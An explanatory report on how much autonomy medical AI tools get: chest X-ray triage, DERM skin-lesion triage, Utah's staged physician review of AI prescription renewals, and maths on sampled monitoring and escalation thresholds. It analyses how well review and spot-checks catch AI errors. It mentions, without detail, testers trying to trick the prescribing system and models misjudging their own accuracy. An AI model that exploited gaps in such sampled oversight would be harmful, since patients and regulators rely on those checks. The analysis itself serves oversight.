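Chest X-rays are a harder test than mammograms because they can show many diseases. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective study of X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had labelled about 63% of the X-rays abnormal and the rest normal. The team set a commercial AI tool to three sensitivity levels and counted the normal X-rays it could report alone at each.

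AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports the results in the first two columns below. The other columns show these results converted to numbers per 1,000 X-rays.

| Sensitivity for abnormal X-rays | Normal X-rays the AI reports alone | Normal X-rays cleared per 1,000 | Abnormal X-rays cleared per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 91 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 175 | 6 |
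| 98% | 52.7% | 196 | 13 |

The middle setting provides most of the saving. With it, the AI clears 84 more normal X-rays than with the strictest setting, and about 6 more abnormal ones. At the next setting, the AI clears only 21 more normal X-rays and again about 6 more abnormal ones, so nearly a quarter of the additional X-rays it clears are abnormal.

Whether clearing adds harm depends on how many of the 13 abnormal X-rays a radiologist would have caught. Even the loosest setting looks cautious next to the hospitals' own radiology reports, which had a sensitivity of only 87.2%, but the radiologists would still read the other X-rays and miss some findings there.

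The severity of the misses matters too. At the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, the AI had a critical miss rate of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the reports (HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*), so an AI that only matched radiologists' sensitivity would cause more harm than they do. Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they know why the patient needed the X-ray. According to Links Medicus, the AI had no more critical misses than the reports at sensitivities of 95.4% or higher. All three settings in the table are above that level.

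Outpatients are usually healthier than hospital inpatients. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, about 71% of 14,057 outpatient X-rays showed nothing that needed action. The AI correctly cleared 20.6% of all X-rays and missed a finding in another 0.3%. It missed a significant finding in 0.06%, or about 8 X-rays, and missed no critical findings. With so few significant misses, the absence of critical ones is reassuring but does not prove that their rate is zero.

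Both studies ran the AI on existing images and counted the decisions it would have made. Plesner said in RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays* that the method needs a trial in live use before hospitals adopt it widely.

### DERM and the second look at benign skin lesions

British hospitals use DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics, to check for skin cancer in patients whose family doctor has urgently referred them with a suspicious mole or other lesion. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice about what to watch for. If it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do.

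*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) combined the published studies and found that DERM had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4% for cancer. It estimates that DERM might let about half of all patients go home without a dermatologist's assessment, while missing a small number of cancers.

Hospitals can add a second read, in which a dermatologist checks the images before the patient gets the all-clear. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new treatments and technology, considered this in its 2024 draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*. It accepted that a second read could reduce missed cancers, but doubted whether it would still free up dermatologists. Because the existing evidence left the benefit unclear, NICE asked for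 studies comparing DERM, an AI tool that assesses skin lesions, with and without a professional's review.

The draft prices DERM at £30 per referral and a second read by one of the company's dermatologists at another £17. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so about 60 of every 1,000 patients have it, and DERM misses about 2.3 of those at a sensitivity of 96.1%. If DERM labels 500 of the 1,000 benign, second reads for all 500 cost £8,500. As a rough estimate, that is £3,600 for each missed cancer found if the reader catches them all, or £4,500 if the reader catches 80%.

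The cost of finding each missed cancer rises if DERM makes fewer mistakes. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes an evaluation of more than 33,500 patients in which 99.8% of DERM's all-clears were correct. At that rate, 500 all-clears would include one missed cancer, and finding it through second reads would cost at least £8,500. These estimates leave out the healthy patients whom a second reader would refer unnecessarily. Referring 2% of the 500 would add about 10 unnecessary appointments.

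Whether £3,600 or £8,500 is worth paying depends mostly on which cancers DERM misses. Basal cell carcinoma grows slowly and rarely spreads, so a delay usually does limited harm, but melanoma can kill. According to company data in the draft, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma is 95%, and NICE's committee pointed out that 1 in 20 people with melanoma could wrongly get an all-clear. A second read would be good value if it mainly caught melanomas, but might not be if it mainly caught slow-growing cancers.

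Dermatologists who review photographs also miss cancers. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0% and the dermatologists' was 97.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. A second reader sees the same photographs as DERM, so both could miss cancers that do not look like cancer in a photograph.

Policy has moved towards autonomy despite these gaps. NICE's 2024 draft guidance recommended DERM only for research. Its final guidance allows the NHS to use DERM for three years, with or without a second read, while hospitals collect more evidence (NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*). In December 2025, NHS England recommended that hospitals using DERM move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. But Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance among both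 patients and clinicians to using AI with no dermatologist involved.

NICE's final *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* still requires a professional to review results for people with black or brown skin. Only about 3% of the data available for the draft came from this group. The early evidence suggested that DERM is probably just as accurate for them, but because that evidence is thin, the requirement applies regardless of the software's confidence about a lesion.

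## Reducing physician review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

British hospitals decide for themselves when they are confident enough to drop the second read of DERM's all-clears. Utah, by contrast, has set in advance how many cases physicians must check before they can reduce their review of software that renews prescriptions.

The company Doctronic runs the first of these pilots. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a rule so that a company can test a product. The terms of Doctronic's pilot are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

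A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, for anything newer, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs includes no controlled substances.

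The software escalates a request to a physician if the case falls outside its guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's answers suggest a complication. It always escalates if Surescripts lists a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients in the signed agreement | When physicians check the AI's renewals |
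|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase 1, no renewal takes effect until a physician reviews it, so the escalation rate is 100%. In phase 2, a physician reviews a request before the renewal takes effect only if the software or a person escalates it. The software escalated 28% of requests in the pilot's first five months. Phase 3 keeps the same escalation rule, but physicians also stop checking most renewals after they take effect. The largest increase in autonomy therefore comes between phases 1 and 2, after only 250 patients.

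Phase 2 protects patients better the faster physicians review renewals. If a physician spots a mistaken renewal the next day, the patient may have taken only a tablet or two, but after a month the patient may have finished the bottle.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) gives the figure as 250 patients, while Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The signed agreement also refers to patients, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Fortune had already described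 a separate count for each category, so the company may have planned to work this way from the start.

The change matters most for riskier drugs that few patients request. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If patients requested every drug on the list equally often, the first 250 renewals would include about four for these three drugs combined. Under the old rule, physicians could have stopped checking renewals of these drugs in advance after seeing those four.

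A group also needs the AI office's approval to advance. The agreement lists what the office will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required threshold for any of these measures.

### Nolla and August AI

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began offering Utah patients prescriptions that no doctor has written before. Its app scans the patient's face, scores their acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review:

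| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Prescribe acne creams and gels |
| Physicians check everything in advance | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per group | 100 patients |
| Physicians check everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's software has a harder task than renewing prescriptions because it must assess new patients, yet physicians reduce their review sooner. This makes sense if the severity of an error counts as well as its probability. Nolla can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient.

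The AI office also sets firmer conditions for pilots like Nolla's. Its FAQ says two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage (HealthDay mentions only one). For the pilot to advance, the AI and the physicians must agree at least 95% of the time, and the software must not miss any "hard stop", such as pregnancy or severe acne, that rules out a prescription. The company must report any severe injury within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review.

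August AI, whose pilot the state announced on the same day, does much the same job as Doctronic. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says August AI's software will renew long-term medicines for stable adults after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. At first, prescribers will review refills before they are issued, but in later phases they will do so only afterwards. According to HealthDay, the company needs written approval before it reduces human oversight.

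### Results from the first nine months

The AI office published the first official account after about three months, on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. When physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as nil, minor or "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the service benefited patients.

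The state released more detailed figures after five months, which TechTarget covered in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians judged its caution necessary in 69% of cases and excessive in 31%.

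For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

| | Physician thinks renewal is fine | Physician has a concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |

(This assumes that a physician who disagreed with a renewal would have held it back, and that one who called an escalation overcautious would have renewed.)

Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The bottom row supports this, because the AI escalated 87 of the 742 requests that physicians thought were fine. But the AI also recommended renewal for 65 of the 258 requests that physicians had a concern about, or 25%. Lowering its threshold for escalation would reduce the number of these renewals, but it would also send doctors more requests that they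 would consider fine.

The AI's error rate looks lower after a second physician's review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that agreement with the AI then rose to 97%. If the second physician saw only the disputed renewals, they sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. About 22 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests would remain, and the AI would have let through about 10% of the requests with a real problem instead of 25%.

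However, getting a second opinion only on disputed renewals can only raise the agreement rate. For a balanced figure, the second physician would also have to check some renewals the first one approved. An agreement rate of 91% would fail the 95% test for Nolla's kind of pilot, while 97% would pass.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the latest figures, which cover January to September 2026, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Physicians raised safety concerns about 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

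Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the five-month figures. The most likely explanation is that the 72% covers only requests that reached a recommendation. Many other requests may have ended earlier, for example because the patient could not prove their identity or wanted a drug not on the list.

If the AI completed the 13 flagged renewals, they make up more than 2% of the renewals it completed. The company's figure of 97% agreement implies fewer than 18 disputed renewals out of 600, so most of the disagreements that remained after a second opinion may have been about safety. The company also reports no adverse events. The state is now checking the company's results with help from ten volunteer clinicians.

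In July 2026, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in phase 1 in October, when Origo reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal. If only renewals completed by the AI count, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250 renewals by the end of September. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes. If the groups match those classes, phase 1 would take almost three years at the current pace, and Utah limits pilots to three years.

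The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and the AI office decides whether to extend it. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, so the office has presumably granted an extension.

### Why agreement is not a harm rate

If physicians agree with 97% of the AI's renewals, the other 3% would not necessarily have harmed patients. A physician may disagree because they want a recent blood test first or prefer a 30-day supply to a 90-day one, and the patient might have come to no harm either way.

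Agreement between the physician and the AI can also hide harm. A careless reviewer may agree with the AI even when it is wrong, and even a careful physician will approve a dangerous renewal if the request leaves out the information that makes it dangerous.

The rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose two systems each have 30 disputed renewals per 1,000. In one, all 30 disputes are about whether a patient on a cholesterol drug is due for a check-up. In the other, 29 are, and the last is about renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer. Both systems have a 97% agreement rate, but only the second has a dispute over a renewal that could kill the patient.

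The absence of adverse events is more relevant to patients, but so far it is a result of the AI and its reviewers together. When a physician rejected a renewal in phase 1, the patient never received it, so the AI's worst recommendations had no chance to cause harm. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen without the reviewers.

Doctronic may also be slow to hear about harm. The agreement requires it to report any bad outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient with internal bleeding will go to an emergency department, and the doctors there may not know how the patient renewed the prescription. To estimate a harm rate, the state would have to follow patients through hospital and pharmacy records for several months after each renewal and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a doctor. The agreement does not provide for a comparison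 group.

### What a run of harmless renewals can show

Suppose the state did follow every patient and found no harm. The harm rate could still be above zero, because rare harms may not show up in a small group. If each renewal has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

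| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Patients harmed in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase 1) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero, but 250 renewals without harm cannot rule out a harm rate of one patient in 100. A bound of 3% may be acceptable for acne creams, which usually cause only dry skin as a side effect, but a bound of 1.2% on serious bleeding would not be acceptable for blood thinners.

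With 250 renewals in every group under the new rule, the 1.2% bound would apply to each group separately. Under the old rule, it applied only to the average of all the drugs, and including vitamins and allergy tablets in that average could have concealed a dangerous group.

The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the software stays the same. But people who try a new AI service in its first months may be younger and healthier than those who come later. The agreement also provides for regular updates, including training the AI on clinical results. After a large update, some of the evidence from the first 1,250 patients would no longer apply.

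It also assumes that the AI acts alone, but in phase 1 it does not. The closest substitute is the number of renewals that would have caused serious harm if the physician had not stopped them. If that number were zero in 250, the same bound would apply, provided the physicians could recognise all such renewals. There were 13 safety concerns by September, so the number may not be zero, but nobody has published how serious those concerns were.

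### What a monthly sample can find

By phase 3, physicians look at only 5–10% of renewals. Suppose Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month and a fault in the software harms one patient in 500, or about two a month. A 10% sample contains 100 renewals, and the chance that it includes at least one harmed patient is:

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰ = 18%

At 18% a month, it takes an average of five to six months for a harmed patient to appear in the sample.

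| Share of renewals checked | Chance each month of including a harmed patient | Average time until one appears | Patients harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10.5 months | 21 |
| 10% | 18% | 5.5 months | 11 |
| 20% | 33% | 3 months | 6 |
| 100% | 86% | 1.2 months | 2 |

A 10% sample includes only one in ten harmed patients, so roughly ten patients come to harm for each one found. This ratio is the same for large and small services, though a large service reaches ten harmed patients sooner.

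These figures are optimistic because they assume the reviewer recognises the error. If reviewers catch only half of such errors, the average time with a 10% sample rises from 5.5 months to 10.5. The company might also mistake one error for bad luck and need to see two or three before it suspects a fault.

However, other checks supplement the sample. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can question them, patients can complain, and a second AI program reviews every conversation. One of these would probably reveal a fault that causes obvious symptoms within days sooner than the sample would. The sample matters more for faults that nobody notices, such as a failure to ask about kidney disease.

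Physicians could find more errors with less work if they chose which renewals to check instead of sampling at random. Suppose every harmful error in the example involved a blood thinner, and blood thinners made up 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals. If physicians checked all 50, they would have an 87% chance each month of seeing a harmed patient, while reviewing half as many renewals as in a 10% random sample. The agreement also includes a full quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but that would miss these errors because the AI did not escalate them.

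### The state's case against requiring full health records

The most disputed feature of the pilot is how little the software may know about a patient. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a hospital stay. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three ways to deal with this:

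- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's full record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but let the patient refuse and record the reason.
- Option C would change nothing.

The office chose Option B. It accepts that full records can support a better decision, but argues that requiring them would add only "modest" safety. The list of drugs already excludes injections, controlled substances and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would rarely change the decision on those that remain. Physicians also approve every renewal in phase 1.

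The memorandum also compares the AI with ordinary practice, which is less careful than patients may assume. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a higher standard than any of these.

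Finally, going without medicines harms people. The memorandum cites estimates that missed medicines are associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and cost $100–300 billion. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman in her 60s who had run out of the blood pressure medicine she had taken successfully for five years. She could not see her doctor for weeks or get approval by phone, so she waited four hours in an emergency department to get the medicine. The physician still opposes the pilot, because it removes the doctor instead of making doctors easier to see.

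The 125,000 deaths are a poor guide to what the pilot could prevent. Many people stop their medicines because of side effects or cost, or because they forget, and a quicker renewal would help few of them. A better estimate would start with the patients who use the service. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten would otherwise have run out of medicine, and that one in 100 of those would have been seriously harmed. The service would then prevent one serious harm per 1,000 renewals. But even if phases 1 and 2 produced 1,250 renewals without harm, the upper bound on harm from the AI's mistakes would still be 2.4 per 1,000, and it would take about 3,000 renewals without harm to show that the service does more good than harm.

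Option A would also limit access less than the memorandum suggests. The memorandum warns that it would shut out many patients, and notes that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But a patient with no records could still get a renewal after a free video appointment, so Option A would exclude only those who refused the appointment or could not manage one.

### What the software cannot see

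Jaiswal, Celi and other researchers replied to such arguments in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. They note that no public information shows that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and conclude that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

Metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, shows how this could happen. Doctors check kidney function in patients who take it, because the drug can build up if the kidneys fail. Suppose a patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription, but the patient feels well and doesn't know. They answer every question honestly, and Surescripts shows nothing unusual. The software could not distinguish this patient from one with healthy kidneys. Lowering the threshold for escalation would send this patient to a physician only if it sent the patients with healthy kidneys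 too.

Physician review may not catch errors caused by missing information. A physician who sees only what the software collected will approve the same renewal, and this will be counted as agreement between the physician and the software. A later spot-check of the same information would also miss the error. More review of the same information therefore leaves the expected harm from these errors almost unchanged, whereas a blood test or a medical record could remove it.

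This also undermines the claim that the riskiest drugs are already off the list. The list in the signed agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan. Nonalgorithmic points out that neither is safe without blood tests. The memorandum itself goes on to propose laboratory checks for some drugs that remained:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
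| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding before each refill, recent laboratory results on file, a 30-day first supply, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Long-term prednisone | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide | Remove from the list |

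The office evidently thought that, for these drugs at least, more information would improve safety more than modestly. It has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. The memorandum also concedes that a patient's history matters most in the care of long-term illness, which is Doctronic's whole business. A narrower rule requiring records only for the drugs that need them would answer most of the objection and keep access easy for patients taking other drugs.

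### Objections from the medical board and lawyers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state in April to suspend it at once. The board argued in its letter that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without this reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told reporters that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history has often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

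The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. This answers the objection only for phase 1, which is meant to test whether that review can stop. The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. If many doctors approve refills from a queue, as the memorandum says, the AI might do no worse than they do, but the memorandum acknowledges that there are few national data on how carefully doctors review each refill.

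Smith also worried that nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but to act before a death it has to learn of problems early. For most of the pilot's first year, it relied on the company's own monthly reports.

Other critics question whether Utah had the authority to do this. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's AI does. The company considers its work part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as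 those for doctors. He calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), published in *Health Affairs Forefront*.

Responsibility for mistakes is another problem. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whom to blame. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that with Doctronic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. In May those terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The AI office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability and must have insurance or cover the risk themselves.

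Liability affects safety as well as compensation, because it gives the company a reason to look for harm. A company that pays for its own reviewers saves money on every case they do not see, regardless of its agreement with the AI office. Patients pay $4 per request, which covers two minutes of work by a physician who costs $120 an hour. This is hard to reconcile with the office's claim that it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

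The board has gained some influence over later pilots. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

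## Choosing how much to escalate

Utah uses the number of patients or prescriptions to decide when physicians can review less. A hospital that knows its trade-off curve can instead compare the cost of each review with the harm it prevents.

### A threshold from two costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out the simplest version of this comparison. Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a case, c the cost of a review and w the cost of an error. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it escalates, the cost is c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

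p < 1 − c/w

If an error is fifty times as bad as a review, the confidence threshold below which a case should be escalated is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. If an error is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. This is Chow's rule, with the penalty for refusing a case equal to how bad a review is relative to an error.

The formula requires a clinic to measure harm and staff time on the same scale, which can expose an implausible assumption. If a review takes six minutes, a ratio of fifty makes an error equivalent to five hours of a clinician's time. That may be about right for a needless referral, but it is far too low for a missed cancer.

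The formula also holds only if p is the true probability. A second theorem in the paper covers software whose confidence is always off by the same amount. If the confidence is 3 percentage points too high, a threshold of 98% works like one of 95%. Expected cost rises with the size of the error in either direction, but overconfidence can do much more damage. Underconfidence wastes at most one review per case, while overconfidence could leave the AI to handle a case with a 20% chance of error, at an expected cost of ten reviews.

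### The thresholds that language models use

Some clinics may let a language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer.

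Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. The basic test included no information about how bad an error would be.

A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column lists the cost ratio calculated from each threshold using the formula.

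| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

None of these models would suit a clinic where one error is as bad as fifty reviews. The first six would act alone too often, and the trend for the last two suggests that they would escalate more than half of cases even if the prediction were certain. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. For example, the thresholds of the two OpenAI models differ by 38 percentage points.

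The models also misestimated their own accuracy. Without the hint, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's estimates were close on average (80%, against an actual accuracy of 78%), but they were 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 too high on one type of comment.

Telling a model how much worse an error is than a review helped most when the model could also reason at length. When an error counted as much as four reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice under that weighting in 62% of cases at first, 64% when told the weighting, and 79% when it could also reason at length. Training it on worked calculations raised this to nearly 100%, even on the film task, which was not in its training.

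However, the trained model took its accuracy from the hint. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the same cost ratio. In a clinic, nobody can give the model its true chance of being right about a patient, so it is safer to set the threshold outside the model and apply it to a score the clinic has tested. None of the tasks was medical, though, and newer models may do better.

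### When the reviewer can be wrong

The theorem counts only the reviewer's labour, so it assumes that every escalated case ends with the right decision. Suppose instead that the reviewer gets a share q of such cases wrong. Escalating then costs c + qw, and it pays only when:

1 − p > c/w + q

If an error counts as much as fifty reviews and the reviewer errs on 3% of such cases, escalation is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error exceeds 2% + 3% = 5%. The confidence the AI needs to decide a case alone therefore falls from 98% to 95%. If the AI has a 4% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is equivalent to 2 reviews when the AI decides and 2.5 when the case is escalated (1 for the review and 1.5 for the reviewer's possible error). A clinic that used the 98% threshold would escalate this case and be worse off.

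For reviewers who see the AI's answer, q depends on how often the AI is wrong. If they catch a share d of its errors and spoil a share u of its correct answers, escalation pays when the AI's chance of error exceeds:

(c/w + u) ÷ (d + u)

The cutoff is 3.1% at the rates in the example of 10,000 decisions (80% and 0.5%). The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught about 20% of wrong suggestions and rejected about 20% of right ones. At those rates, a case would be worth escalating only if the AI had at least about a 55% chance of being wrong.

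The harm from waiting and the delay the case causes other patients both belong in c, so a longer queue lowers the threshold.

### Three decision rules on one curve

A clinic can choose a point on its curve by minimising total cost, by capping serious misses (serious AI errors that reach the patient) or by making the best use of its reviewer hours. These rules can lead to very different choices. To compare them on the 10,000-decision curve, suppose that one in ten of the AI's errors is serious at every level of AI confidence, and that reviewers introduce only minor errors.

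| Rule | Escalation rate | Reviews | Total harmful errors | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost, if any error costs 50 reviews | 20% | 2,000 | 102 | 9.2 |
| At most 5 serious misses | 60% | 6,000 | 77 | 4.7 |
| Best use of 300 reviewer hours, at 6 minutes a review | 30% | 3,000 | 87 | 7.2 |

Under the first rule, the clinic stops after 2,000 reviews because the next 1,000 would prevent a net 15 errors, a benefit worth only 750 reviews. If preventing an error were worth 200 reviews, the clinic would escalate 40% of cases. How much to escalate therefore depends heavily on the value placed on preventing an error, which people may disagree about.

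A ceiling avoids that argument, but meeting it can take many reviews that prevent few serious misses. The last 1,000 reviews under the second rule prevent about half a serious miss and slightly increase the total number of errors. A ceiling can also be impossible to meet. Even if clinicians reviewed everything, 4 serious misses would remain, so a hospital that wanted no more than 3 would need a better AI or better reviewers.

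Checking a ceiling on the rate of serious misses also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 in 10,000, a clinic would have to follow about 6,000 patients and find no serious misses.

Many hospitals are in the third position, with a fixed number of staff. They should rank cases by how much harm each minute of review prevents. Suppose a rash takes two minutes to review and has a 6% chance of an AI error, while a complicated case takes ten minutes and has a 9% chance. If the errors are equally harmful and equally easy to catch, spending ten minutes on five rashes prevents more than three times as much harm as spending ten minutes on the complicated case.

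A fixed review budget implies a limit on how many reviews the clinic will do to prevent one error, even if nobody has stated it. At 3,000 reviews, the clinic's most recent reviews took about 67 per error prevented, and it stopped before the next ones, which would take 143. If its managers think preventing an error is worth 1,000 reviews, the clinic has too few reviewers.

### Severity and reversibility

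The threshold depends on how bad an error is, so one hospital needs several thresholds. If a wrongly booked appointment is as bad as 5 reviews, the basic formula gives a threshold of 80%. If a missed pneumonia is as bad as 500 reviews, it gives 99.8%.

When the rule accounts for reviewer error, the cost of review matters less as severity rises. For an error that could kill, c/w is almost zero, so the rule becomes to escalate whenever the AI is more likely than the reviewer to be wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how often clinicians get its most dangerous decisions wrong before assuming that those decisions should always go to a clinician.

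An error also does less harm if someone can correct it in time. If a pharmacist would catch nine in ten wrong doses before the patient took any, the expected harm from an error might fall from the equivalent of 50 reviews to 5, and the threshold from 98% to 80%. No one can reverse an operation or a fatal dose afterwards, so these decisions need the full threshold.

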